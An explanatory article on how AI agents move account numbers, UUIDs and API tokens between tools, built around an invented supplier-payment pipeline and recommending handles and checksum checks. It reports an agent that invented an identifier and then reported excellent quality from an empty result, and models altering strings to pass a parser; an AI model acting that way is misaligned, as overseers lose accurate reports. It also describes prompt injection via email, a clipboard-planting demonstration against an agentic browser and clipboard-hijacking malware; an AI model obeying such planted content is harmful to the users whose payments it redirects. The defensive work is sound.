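# Security risks when AI agents move identifiers and credentials between tools

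## How an agent moves a value from one tool to another

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it take actions such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. It does this through tools, which are programs the model can call with inputs it chooses. Most useful jobs take several tools in a row, and the agent has to pass something it found with one tool to the next. Often this is a string of characters that must arrive unchanged, such as an identifier or a credential. An identifier is a string that names exactly one thing. Examples include bank account numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses, file hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) and UUIDs (128-bit labels, usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits with hyphens). A credential is a secret string that grants access, such as a password, a private key or an API token, which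 one program presents to another to show that it has permission to act.

An agent's model usually moves an identifier or credential by reading it in one tool's output and writing it out again in its request to the next tool, whereas a person would copy and paste it. Some of the risks come from this rewriting, and the rest come from the people and programs that can access the value along the way.

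### An invented example

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to handle its supplier invoices. An email arrives from Halden Paper with an invoice for 18,400 złoty. The agent has one tool that returns the text of an email, one that looks up a supplier's record in the company's database, and one that instructs the bank to pay. Halden's record lists its account number as 97 9999 0000 0012 3456 7890 4417, in the 26-digit Polish format. The invoice also has an account number, which should match the one in the record.

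The payment tool also needs an API token for the bank. In this first version of the pipeline, the developer has written the token into the agent's standing instructions, and the model copies it into each payment. It is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it without further proof of identity.

### Tokens, context and tool calls

Language models process text as tokens, which are unrelated to API tokens. Each is a whole number that stands for a short piece of text in the model's vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses these tokens in a cycle that Bolin places at the heart of every AI agent. Software turns the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns those back into text. Halden's account number becomes a series of tokens, typically a few digits each. The model generates the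 number afresh instead of moving it as a block, and the number comes out right because the correct digits are by far the most probable continuation of the text so far.

The context is the text so far, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every earlier tool call and result that still fits. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments, which are values such as the recipient of a payment. In Codex, the arguments are text in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and an ID links each call to its result.

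An ordinary program called the harness sends the model the context, runs the tool call the model writes, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The model itself never contacts the bank. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

### The route of the account number

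Halden's number starts in the supplier database, where anyone who can edit the record can change it. Whoever runs the lookup tool can also change it. The number on the invoice is less trustworthy because whoever wrote the email chose it.

The harness then puts some or all of the tool's output into the context. If the output is long, the harness can paste it in, cut it to a fixed length, or save it to a file that the agent searches or reads in portions. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) examines this choice with agents that operate a geochemistry simulator whose reports run to 846,800 characters. Agents that worked from an outline of the saved file computed the correct value about as often as agents that received pasted text, but they gave it as their answer less often. In one case, the simulator wrote the correct value in two places, and the answer depended on which copy the agent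 read. A supplier record is far shorter than these reports, but if it lists a closed account above the current one, an agent could similarly use the wrong account, even without an attack.

Next, the harness sends the context outside the company to the model's provider, sometimes through a router, an intermediary service that can read the requests and responses it forwards. In Codex, the destination is a setting that can point to any service that accepts the same request format. The provider and the router's operator can both read the email, the account number and the bank's API token, and either could change what the model receives.

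The model then writes the payment call. Everything in its context, including the text of the email, influences which digits it writes. An attacker can therefore write an email designed to change what the agent does, which is called prompt injection. The model can also miscopy the number with no attacker involved. The finished call travels back by the same route, and a malicious router could swap the account number on the way. The harness would then receive a well-formed call with no sign of the change.

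The harness reads the call and runs the payment tool. This is the last step before money moves at which the company's own code holds the number, and anyone who controls the machine can read or change the number at this step. The tool's operator can do the same at the next step. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach. Codex does not sandbox tools from outside servers, so those tools must enforce their own limits.

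The number stays in the conversation after the payment. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, partly so that the provider need not store it. In the Halden pipeline, the bank's API token therefore passes through the router at every step, including the steps that only read email. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. In an early version, the model wrote a summary to do this, so a number read before the summary and used in a payment after it would have been rewritten once more. The current version relies on an encrypted item that the harness cannot read.

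An agent can avoid much of this rewriting. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes two ways of using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. With direct tool calls, every intermediate result passes through the model. A meeting transcript copied from Google Drive to a sales database passes through twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. Anthropic also warns that models may make more copying mistakes with large documents or complex data. In the alternative, the model writes a short program that fetches the value and passes it to the next tool, and the value stays in the program's memory. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a version of this in which the results of the program's tool calls never enter the model's context. However, the company must then run code written by a model, which requires sandboxing, resource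 limits and monitoring.

### Integrity and secrecy

An account number needs integrity, meaning that the bank must receive exactly the string in the supplier's record. It needs little secrecy, since Halden prints it on every invoice. The API token needs both, and a loss of secrecy does more harm. If the model miscopies the token, the bank will almost certainly refuse the request and somebody will notice the error. A thief who reads the token can use it while it continues to work for the company, so the theft may go unnoticed.

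Miscopied identifiers can cause failures that are much harder to notice. In *When AI Acts on the Wrong Identity*, Hogkinson, a security researcher at Cisco, describes a model replacing one valid identifier with another. An automated response to malware then isolates a clean computer, leaves the infected one on the network, and is logged as successful. A made-up identifier usually causes an error because it matches nothing, but the job completes when the wrong identifier exists. Hogkinson uses hypothetical cases and gives no figures for how often this happens, but the mechanism is clear. It is most worrying in systems with identifiers that differ by only a few characters.

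Some strings are both identifiers and credentials. Amazon's storage service S3 lets a customer create a presigned URL, a link that names one stored file and carries a signature made with the creator's credentials. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes these links as "bearer tokens that grant access to those who possess them". Anyone with the link can use it repeatedly until it expires, which can take up to seven days. A link made for uploading can also overwrite the existing file of that name. A miscopied link will normally fail because the request has to match what the creator signed, but this check doesn't stop someone from using a leaked link. A developer who treats these links as ordinary addresses and lets them pass through the model's context is putting credentials there.

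### What a clipboard does, and how malware abuses it

The clipboard is an area of memory that the operating system shares among programs. One program puts text in, and another takes it out unchanged. The text lacks provenance, the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since, so a pasted account number looks the same whether it came from the supplier's invoice or from somewhere else.

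The clipboard is also open to all applications, according to *About the Clipboard* in Microsoft's developer documentation for Windows. The page says a program should move data only on the user's command, but this is a convention that only well-behaved programs follow. Windows keeps a counter that rises whenever the clipboard's contents change, but the counter doesn't show who changed them, and hardly anyone paying a bill will look at it.

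Clipboard hijacking exploits this openness. Malware on the victim's computer frequently checks the clipboard for text formatted like an account number or wallet address. When it finds a match, it replaces the copied text with the attacker's number or address, which the victim then pastes.

An early Polish case closely resembles the Halden payment. *New VB malware that changes bank account number when copying from clipboard* (CERT Polska, 2013) describes a program that replaced any copied 26-digit account number with one fixed in its code, keeping the original spacing. The victims had been copying from bills, shop emails and chat messages. CERT Polska, the Polish computer emergency response team, counted more than 3,000 infected machines. A simpler version, which CERT Polska (2014) analysed the following January, checked the clipboard once a second for 26 digits, either in a row or in the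 usual groups. *Middle Income Malware Actors in Poland* (Siewierski, 2014) explains that such crude programs worked because people tend not to check that pasted text matches what they copied, especially when it is a 26-digit number.

People who do check a pasted address tend to look at its first and last characters. *EthClipper* (Ivanov and Yan, 2021) presents an attack that exploits this habit in people who keep cryptocurrency in a hardware wallet, a separate device that displays the recipient's address and signs the payment only after the owner confirms it. An attacker can generate billions of accounts in advance and index their addresses by first and last characters. When the victim copies an address, the malware replaces it on the clipboard with the most similar stored address.

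An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal characters. To have a fake ready that matches *N* of them, an attacker must store one account for each of the 16^*N* combinations, and each account takes 104 bytes for the address and its private key. Ivanov and Yan observed that users check at most four characters at each end. Matching those eight characters takes about 447 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. They estimate that an attacker with off-the-shelf computers and network storage could match ten characters with a 50% chance of having a suitable fake ready. Address poisoning, which plants a lookalike address in the victim's transaction history, also relies on users checking only the ends of an address.

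Microsoft (2026) reports a campaign, active since February 2026, in which malware alters identifiers and steals credentials from the clipboard. It checks the clipboard about every 500 milliseconds and replaces several kinds of wallet address with substitutes that match the first two characters or the last one. It also copies private keys and seed phrases, the 12 or 24 words from which a wallet's keys can be rebuilt, and sends them to the attacker with screenshots.

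### Where an agent differs from a person at a keyboard

An attacker may need only to send an email to reach the Halden payment, whereas a clipboard hijacker has to run on the victim's machine. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this kind of attack with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token from all the text before it, including both the company's instructions and the stranger's email. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

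He also advises companies to log enough to spot an attack, potentially including everything the model receives and writes. That is sound advice, but in pipelines like Halden's, full logs contain every account number the agent handled, whereas a clipboard normally holds only the last item copied. The logs also contain the API token if it was ever in the context, and any memory the agent keeps between sessions may hold the same values.

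People notice things that an agent may miss. A bookkeeper who has paid Halden for years may remember that it uses a different bank, or find the tone of the email odd. CERT Polska's *VBKlip 2.0* (2014) describes bank customers who saw that a pasted account number differed from the one they had copied. They suspected the clipboard and typed the number by hand, then watched it change on the screen, because this newer malware did not use the clipboard. An agent that sends its call and receives "payment accepted" has no similar chance to notice a changed number unless a developer adds a check.

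Software is better than people at checking whether two numbers match. A harness can compare all 26 digits with the supplier's record on every payment in well under a second, and its accuracy doesn't decline over thousands of invoices. The comparison has to run in code, because a model asked whether two numbers match generates its answer as text, and that answer can be wrong.

Some agents operate a desktop or browser by clicking and typing, as a person does, and can use the real clipboard. This lets them copy values exactly but also exposes them to clipboard hijackers. They can also put malicious content on the clipboard that the computer's user later pastes. Fortune (2025) reported a demonstration against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, in which the buttons on a web page secretly copied a malicious link. Once the agent clicked a button, the link stayed on the clipboard,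 ready for the user's next paste. According to Android Authority, the hacker, who ran the demonstration on his own website, explained that the page's script did the copying, so the text never reached the model and the model's training against prompt injection could not help.

So the Halden payment can go wrong in four ways. The model can miscopy the account number, and how likely this is depends on the model and the string. An attacker can plant a wrong number in the email or the supplier's record, which the model will copy exactly. Someone between the model and the bank can alter a number that the model wrote correctly. Or someone can steal the API token, in which case Halden still receives its 18,400 złoty on time and the company has no failed payment to alert it.

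## Copying errors and how short references prevent them

A copying error is an unintended change to a string when the model writes it out again. These errors rarely matter in prose, because readers can tell what a misspelled word should be, but an account number with one wrong digit identifies a different account or none. Better models make fewer copying errors, though avoiding the copying is more reliable. The harness shows the model a handle, a short label such as A2 that stands for the account number, and substitutes the number when the model uses the label in a tool call.

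### Why random strings are hard to copy

Random strings take many tokens for their length. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, Hale ran a UUID through OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and got 24. English prose takes about 1.25 tokens per word. Dexter's engineering post *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* puts a UUID at about 10 tokens. The count depends on the tokenizer and the string, but the model has to get every token right to copy a UUID correctly.

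*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that random strings also lack redundancy. In an English sentence, grammar and meaning narrow down the next word and help the model recover from a mistake. But after the digits 97 9999 0000 00, the next digit of an account number could be any of ten, and the neighbouring digits don't show whether it is wrong. The model can only get the digit right by finding the original earlier in its context.

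Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, copy strings using a mechanism called an induction head, which *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The network finds where the last few tokens it wrote occurred earlier and predicts whatever came next there. For example, a model that has just written 0012 3456 finds those digits in the supplier's record and continues with 7890. The match leads to the right place because a short run of characters usually occurs only once in a random string.

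The method fails when the same run of characters occurs in several places. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with copying by position, in which the model would work out that it needs, say, the fifteenth character and retrieve it. Copying by position works for any string, but the distance back to the original changes with the string's length, and transformers don't easily learn to adjust for that. Wen and colleagues conjecture that models mix the two methods. They trained a small model to copy strings and found signs of both in which earlier tokens it attended to, including attention to wrong tokens in places that looked like the right one.

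A model copies dependably by matching the digits it has just written to the same digits in the source, but this match can fail to distinguish near-twins, which are identifiers that differ by only a few characters. Suppose Halden's record lists a current account, 97 9999 0000 0012 3456 7890 4417, and a closed account at the same bank, 49 9999 0000 0012 3456 7890 4408. The two numbers share their 22 middle digits. When the model has written everything up to the final 44, its most recent digits match both accounts, and the next two could be 17 or 08. The only earlier digits that differ are the first two, at the start of the string. The model can also use other information, such as the word "current" in the record, and it will usually choose correctly.

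Similar-looking identifiers are common in real systems. The three category UUIDs in Dexter's example all start with 019befe8 because this type of UUID begins with its creation time. Records that a program creates within about a minute of each other will often have IDs that start with the same characters.

### The chance of an error-free copy

Small error rates add up over a long string. Suppose the model has a chance *e* of getting any one token wrong, and errors are independent. It then gets each token right with probability 1 − *e*, and all *T* tokens in the string right with probability (1 − *e*)^*T*. The chance of at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*, which is close to *T* × *e* when *T* × *e* is small.

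If we assume that *e* is 0.00001, or one wrong token in 100,000, an agent has a 0.99999^24 chance, or about 0.99976, of copying a 24-token UUID correctly. About 1 copy in 4,200 is wrong, so an agent that copies 5,000 UUIDs a month would make 1.2 wrong copies on average. An agent may also write the same identifier several times in one job, for instance in a lookup, a payment and a ledger entry. Those three copies total 72 tokens, so about 1 job in 1,400 would contain an error.

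The value of *e* is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every token is equally risky, which probably isn't true. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between a model's score for the correct next token and its score for the strongest competitor. Most correct tokens had a wide margin, and the errors clustered where the margin was thin. In one case, a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but got every surrounding token right.

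A few awkward tokens may therefore cause most of the copying errors. Some identifiers would then fail repeatedly while thousands of others never fail, and an average error rate would be a poor guide to either group. Retrying the same request does not fix this, since a model that always picks its highest-scoring token will tend to repeat the mistake.

### Altered strings and swapped identifiers

When a model copies a string, it can alter it or replace it with another real identifier from its context. The harm from an altered string depends on how many of the possible strings are in use. A random UUID has 122 random bits, so a UUID with one wrong character almost certainly matches nothing, and the lookup fails. Sequential customer numbers leave few gaps. If 60,000 of the 100,000 possible five-digit numbers belong to customers, a number with a wrong digit will often belong to another customer.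 An essay on tianpan.co imagines a support agent that makes this kind of error and refunds acct_7H9j2 instead of acct_7H9j3, so that every step of the job succeeds but the wrong customer gets the money.

The essay also argues that models tend to corrupt the random-looking middle of a string, so the result still passes a format check. It offers no data for this. If this is true, a person who checks only the first and last few characters would miss most of these errors.

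An identifier that matches nothing can also do harm without raising an error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analysed factory data using twelve tools, each of which accepted any string as an identifier. When asked about quality problems at the bonding station, the agent made up a plausible identifier, and its query returned no rows. The agent took the empty result to mean there had been no failures and reported that quality was excellent. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, the model, Qwen3-32B, invented 43% of the identifier values. These were not copying errors, but the payment tool in the Halden pipeline would also be vulnerable to them if it accepted any string.

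Hogkinson calls replacing an identifier with another real one "AI identity corruption". Besides the wrongly isolated computer, he describes an agent that resets the wrong employee's password and leaves the compromised account active. He adds that the same request may succeed once and go wrong the next time, which makes the fault hard to reproduce. He reports no measurements. Dexter gives no rates either, but says that its developers saw such errors in practice. Models sometimes returned a UUID with two characters swapped, confused one UUID with another, or invented one, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more UUIDs.

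A trial by Talos, Cisco's security research group, shows that a language model can carry material from one case into another within a session. Talos's incident-response team used language models to draft reports on tabletop exercises, in which a client's staff talk through an imaginary cyberattack. When the team edited several sample reports in one session, content from one report's source notes appeared in another report, even after the team had deleted those notes from the project's reference documents. The team responded by running each prompt in a new session.

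Cisco Talos doesn't give a contamination rate or say whether the material that crossed over included identifiers. The team chose a type of report that an author can check at a glance, and contrasted it with forensic reports, whose timestamps and file paths are hard to verify by hand. An agent that handles many suppliers in one long session runs a similar risk. Halden's number stays in the context while the agent pays the next supplier, so the model can copy it by mistake.

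A wrong string in a tool's log does not prove that the model miscopied it. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 47,828 shell calls (commands an agent sends to the operating system). They found that the Bash tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. When failures in production were judged from the record of the agent's steps, 95.1% were attributed to the model, although the path between model and program had caused more than half of them.

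Account numbers and UUIDs should mostly avoid this problem because they contain no backslashes. File paths, passwords and long links are more likely to be affected. A developer who finds a changed string should therefore compare what the model wrote with what the tool received before looking for a better model.

### Tests with long lists

Haque and colleagues published the largest of these transcription tests in January 2026. They gave 11 models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers, each with about 28 digits, and asked for Python code that assigned every number to its own variable. A run counted as perfect only if every number appeared in the code exactly as given. They did 2,200 runs at each list length, split into two batches with slightly different prompts.

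At 100 numbers, 909 runs were perfect, or about 41%. At 300 and 500 numbers, none were.

The 41% is an average over models with very different results. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss:120b was perfect in every run at 100 numbers, and its smaller version was perfect in 99% of runs. Six of the 11 models never produced a perfect run. Model size was a poor predictor of success, since the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 succeeded in 94.5% of runs, while a DeepSeek coding model with 236 billion parameters never did.

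These results are weak evidence about how reliably a model copies one identifier into one call. A payment call contains a single account number, whereas a list of 500 numbers requires thousands of tokens of output. At that length the two best models never got beyond 271 and 259 numbers respectively, which suggests that they hit an output limit or stopped early. Haque and colleagues suspect this but cannot confirm it, because they did not analyse the raw outputs. In 56.5% of runs at 500 numbers, the output contained none of the expected numbers. In those runs the model had lost the task, which is a different fault from miscopying a digit. The scoring was also strict and counted a rounded number or a dropped final zero as missing.

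The choice of models is another limit. Haque and colleagues ran only open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local servers. Several were already old by 2026. Many companies instead use larger models through a provider.

The perfect runs are more useful for estimating how often a single identifier is miscopied. In about 200 runs, gpt-oss:120b copied about 20,000 numbers of 28 digits without an error. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700, if errors are independent. That limit is reassuring for a small business, but less so for a bank that handles millions of payments.

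### Tests with single strings

More recent tests use stronger models and more closely resemble copying one identifier. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of random lower-case letters, from 30 to 3,000 characters long. All four copied them almost perfectly. A UUID has 36 characters, which is near the short, easier end of this range.

But there were only 50 trials at each length, far too few to reveal an error that happens once in 4,200 copies. Even 50 perfect copies of a 30-character string would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The longest strings are more informative. If a model copied all 50 strings of 3,000 characters perfectly, its error rate would probably be below 1 in 50,000 characters, or fewer than about 1 wrong copy in 1,400 for a 36-character UUID. That would still be consistent with the assumed rate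 of 1 in 4,200.

Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately models copy random strings of capitals, small letters and digits, in the style of the OpenSSH keys that administrators use to log in to servers. DeepSeek V4 Pro copied 99.2% of them exactly. Among cheaper models, GPT-4.1 nano copied 81.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 78.4%. Three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, copied between 43% and 67%. Developers often assign routine steps such as data entry to a small model to save money, and those steps may copy the most identifiers.

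Zhang and colleagues also built a remedy, CopyGen, which adjusts the model's token scores while it copies. It raised one small model's score on these strings from 42.8% to 100% and another's from 53.6% to 74.8%. CopyGen needs access to the model's internal state, so a company that rents a model through a provider cannot install it.

The strongest models in these tests still make errors on repetitive text. Guo and colleagues found that models which copied random strings almost perfectly failed on long runs of the same letter, either stopping early or carrying on too long. Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on long binary strings and on lists of 200 to 500 measurements with repeating patterns. All three failed on a substantial share of these inputs, and accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%. In another of their tests, on 1,000-character strings,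 accuracy fell steadily as the strings became more repetitive.

Halden's number has a run of only six zeros, far less repetition than these tests used. The results are more relevant to nearly identical identifiers, because two account numbers that share 22 digits are also a form of repetition. But neither group tested such pairs directly, and Haque and colleagues list near-duplicate values with long shared prefixes as a test for future work. The mechanism behind the risk is well supported, but the error rate for such pairs won't be known until someone runs that test on current models.

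### Strings read from images

Some agents read identifiers from screenshots, scans or photographs, so the model has to recognise the characters before it can copy them. In *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) gave 3,000 photographs of Swedish receipts to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model called ARIA, and compared the models' readings of five fields with the correct values. Many of the receipts had creases, and some photographs included hands or knees.

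Organisation numbers, which identify Swedish companies, caused 351 of GPT-4o's 644 errors. In 233 of these, the model found the right number but misread it slightly, for instance by reading an 8 as a 3. In another 94, it gave a number that clearly wasn't a misreading of the receipt, and Pelgrom and Grahn attribute these numbers to the training data. ARIA made far more errors on this field (1,891), but 1,845 of them were blanks, which someone has to fill in but which can't send money to the wrong company.

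Both models are now old, and current ones probably read images better. But whichever model reads a photographed receipt, a program has no reliable string to check the copied identifier against, whereas it can compare a copy of text with the original character by character. An agent should therefore take the identifier from an image only when there is no underlying text or database to take it from.

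### Replacing identifiers with handles

Most of the errors described so far can happen only when the model writes out the identifier, and the harness can remove that step. Before it sends a tool's output to the model, the harness replaces each identifier with a short handle and stores the pair in a reference table. When the model uses the handle in a tool call, the harness looks it up and passes the stored identifier to the tool. Anthropic's code-execution method achieves much the same thing by using a program to carry values between tools, but unlike handles, it requires the company to run code written by a model.

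Hale tested this substitution at Boundary, which makes a toolkit for AI developers. He gave Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, 200 named items in 100 classes and had it list each class ID once, with the names and number of its items. He counted misspelled IDs, dropped IDs and incorrect counts as errors. With UUIDs as class IDs, the model averaged 48.5 errors over two runs (29 and 68). When the harness replaced the UUIDs with whole numbers and translated them back, the model averaged 5.5 errors (5 and 6). It averaged 6 when the class IDs were whole numbers from the start, so the improvement came from the shorter labels.

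The advantage disappeared on an easier task with 100 items in 50 classes, where every version produced between 2 and 4 errors. On the larger task, Opus 4, a more capable Anthropic model, reached 100% accuracy with whole numbers and 80% with UUIDs.

This is a small test by a vendor considering whether to build the technique into its product. Two runs with 29 and 68 errors give only a rough average, the models are no longer current, and the error count mixes copying with arithmetic. Hale's summary describes a fall from about 50% to under 5%, but his counts average 48.5 and 5.5 errors per 100 classes, so the second figure should be over 5%. Still, the gap between 5 or 6 errors and 29 or more is too large to be explained by rounding, and it is in the direction the theory predicts. Hale advises developers to measure the effect on their own task.

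### A reference table for the Halden payment

In a second version of the Halden pipeline, the harness builds a reference table as the tools return results. A search for "Halden" in the supplier database finds Halden Paper and an unrelated company, Halden Packaging. The harness stores three account numbers.

| Handle | Description shown to the model | Value kept by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Halden Paper, closed account | 49 9999 0000 0012 3456 7890 4408 |
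| A2 | Halden Paper, current account | 97 9999 0000 0012 3456 7890 4417 |
| A3 | Halden Packaging, current account | 59 9999 0000 0098 7654 3210 5523 |

The model receives only the first two columns. It compares the descriptions with the invoice and writes a payment call with A2 as the recipient and 18,400 złoty as the amount. The harness finds A2 in the table and sends the 26-digit account number to the bank. If the bank's confirmation repeats the number, the harness replaces it with A2 before the model sees it. When the agent reports to the bookkeeper, the harness fills in the supplier's name and the real number, as tianpan.co recommends, so the model doesn't write the number there either.

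The email needs the same treatment because the invoice also contains an account number. A database returns its values in labelled fields, but in an email the harness has to search for anything that looks like an account number. The harness should remove spaces and hyphens before comparing strings, so that the same number always gets the same handle. If the number in the invoice matches the one in Halden's record, the model sees A2 in both places. A different number would get a new handle, A4, which would reveal the mismatch without anyone having to compare 26 digits.

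The payment tool should then accept only certain handles. JSON Schema, a standard way to describe a tool's arguments, lets a developer list the permitted values. Here the permitted recipients would be A2 and A3. The list would exclude A1, because that account is closed, and A4, because it came from an email. The harness rejects any value not on the list, including a raw account number that the model found in text the search had missed. The invented identifiers in *The Semantic Training Gap* would have failed this check before any query ran.

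The essay on tianpan.co describes a similar rule that gives each handle a type, so a tool that expects an account rejects the handle of an invoice or a customer. Some systems can also block the model from generating anything outside a fixed format. The harness should still check the argument, because something could change it after the model writes it.

Handles such as A1, A2 and A3 are easy to copy, but if the model writes one in place of another, the result is still a valid handle and the payment goes to the wrong company. Dexter uses random six-character codes such as a7x2k9. With about 2.2 billion possible codes, a miscopied one will almost certainly match nothing, and the harness will reject it. Dexter's own reason for using codes was that the model sometimes confused plain numbers with the many amounts and percentages in its prompts. Codes take more tokens than a letter and a digit,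 so slips are slightly more likely, but nearly all of them can be detected. That seems a good trade for payments, particularly when the table is long.

Short labels also need enough description for the model to choose between them. If the harness had shown the model only A1, A2 and A3, the model would have had to guess. Tasks that depend on the characters themselves, such as finding the bank code within an account number, belong in a tool that works on the stored value.

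### Handles that outlast one turn

Dexter keeps its table for a single request and then discards it. That suits a task such as sorting an invoice line into a category, where the model answers once. But an agent that pays invoices makes many requests and may look up a supplier at the start of a session and pay it an hour later, so the table has to last for the whole session, as tianpan.co proposes.

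The main danger in a longer session is reusing handles. Suppose the harness restarts its numbering at A1 with every search. The agent finds Halden's current account as A2, then searches for another supplier, and A2 now refers to that supplier's account. The earlier result is still in the model's context, so the model may write A2 when referring to Halden's account. The harness will then pay the other supplier, and nothing in the call will look wrong. The harness should therefore never reassign a handle within a session.

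A lasting table helps when the conversation gets too long and the harness has the model summarize it. The model only has to carry over "pay Halden, A2", while the 26 digits stay unchanged in the table. The model could still omit the handle or attach it to the wrong name in the summary. The harness can reduce that risk by adding a fresh list of handles and descriptions after each summary.

The developer must also decide what a handle refers to if the record changes during the session. A2 could stand for the digits that the harness first read, or for the account that the database lists for Halden when the agent pays. Fixed digits may be out of date by then. A live reference picks up a legitimate change of bank but also a fraudulent one, so the money could go to an account that nobody had seen when they approved the payment. For payments, it is safer to fix the digits and stop the payment if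 the record has since changed.

Handles have no meaning outside their own table. If one agent tells another to pay A2, the second agent's table may contain a different A2. The first agent's harness should translate the handle back into the original value before sending the message, or both agents should share one table. A service with many customers needs a separate table for each, so that a handle from one customer's session can never refer to another customer's records.

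### What handles leave open

The essay on tianpan.co claims that handles reduce the error rate at the copying step to zero. The harness does reproduce the stored string exactly, but the model still has to choose the right handle. It could confuse Halden Paper with Halden Packaging and write A3, which is on the permitted list, so the harness would pass on the wrong company's 26-digit account number.

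*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) treats this kind of mistake as a distinct problem. In its tasks, several records could plausibly match a request because two people or objects share a name, the right record depends on a date or version, or the same project name appears in several systems. It grades the harm by the action, from opening the wrong document to deleting the wrong record. These tasks resemble the Halden table, where one pair of accounts differs by company name and another by date.

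Developers can make the choice easier by describing each handle more fully and leaving out records the agent has no reason to use. If the invoice has a tax number, code can also narrow the list to the supplier with that number before the model sees the list. When more than one candidate is still plausible, the agent should stop and ask.

The table can also hold a false value. Someone may have edited Halden's record, or a model may have misread the number from a scanned form when the company registered the supplier. Every payment using A2 would then go to the wrong account, even without a copying error. Checksums and look-ups can catch some false values before the call runs, but they must be run on the stored number, because the handle contains no information about it.

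## Checking the value itself before the call runs

Just before the Halden payment, the harness translates the handle A2 back into a 26-digit account number, which it can then examine in ordinary code. It can check the format, look for stray characters, verify the checksum, look up the account, compare the number with the supplier's record, and ask the bank whose account it is. The quickest checks come first, and the harness should stop the payment at the first failure. The early checks detect a damaged number but don't protect against an attacker, whose own account number is valid.

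### Format

A harness can reject any Polish account number that isn't exactly 26 digits. The payment tool's definition can express this rule as a JSON Schema pattern, and the check takes microseconds. It catches truncated numbers and dropped or repeated digits, which are likely to occur in the run of six zeros in Halden's number. It misses any error that replaces one digit with another.

A format check misses most single-digit errors in a random UUID, because 30 of the 32 hexadecimal digits can be anything. Of the other two, one is always 4 and the other is always 8, 9, a or b. If the model gets a single digit wrong, a strict format check will detect it about 1 time in 18.

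Rejecting a string can make matters worse if the harness then asks the model to try again. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) asked agents to pass awkward strings unchanged to strict tools, to identify the model behind each agent from its mistakes. If a model garbled a string, for instance by adding stray whitespace, the tool refused the call and the agent retried. Llama-3-70B often repaired the call, while the smaller Llama-3-8B tended to make local changes, such as cutting the argument short, and often got stuck retrying. These are old models, and Zhao and colleagues chose the strings to cause failures, so the results don't give an error rate for account numbers. But they show that a model may change an identifier to get it past a parser. After a rejection, the harness should fetch the value again from its own store or stop.

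### Invisible and lookalike characters

Text from emails, web pages and PDFs can contain invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, which computers still process as a character. It can also contain different characters that look alike. The Cyrillic а and the Latin a usually look identical on screen but have different codes.

Suppose Halden's invoice has a zero-width space in the middle of the account number. The harness searches the email for 26 digits, finds two shorter runs, and doesn't create a handle, so the number is never checked against the supplier's record. The harness should therefore ignore spaces, hyphens and invisible characters when it searches incoming text, and log any invisible characters it finds.

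The harness should remove ordinary spaces from the value in the outgoing call, then accept only the digits 0 to 9. In Python, a developer should write this rule as `[0-9]`, because the usual shorthand `\d` also accepts digits from Arabic, Devanagari and other scripts. The main drawback is false alarms, since many legitimate invoices contain non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but fail the check.

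Names are harder to check because they legitimately contain letters such as ł and ø. If a second supplier registered as "Halden Paper" with a Cyrillic а, the two names would look the same to a bookkeeper. The harness can flag any name that mixes alphabets, since few real company names do.

### The IBAN checksum

A checksum is a small part of a string that software calculates from the rest. If one part changes without the other, they usually no longer match. In an IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, the checksum is the two digits after the country code. A Polish account number is an IBAN without the letters PL, so the checksum in Halden's number is 97.

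The check on the specimen IBAN GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 works as follows:

1. Remove the spaces and move the first four characters to the end, which gives WEST12345698765432GB82.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. W becomes 32, E 14, S 28, T 29, G 16 and B 11, which gives 3214282912345698765432161182.
3. Divide by 97. The remainder is 1, as it must be for a valid IBAN.

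If the final digit of the account number changes from 2 to 3, the long number becomes 3214282912345698765433161182. The remainder is now 28, so the harness rejects it.

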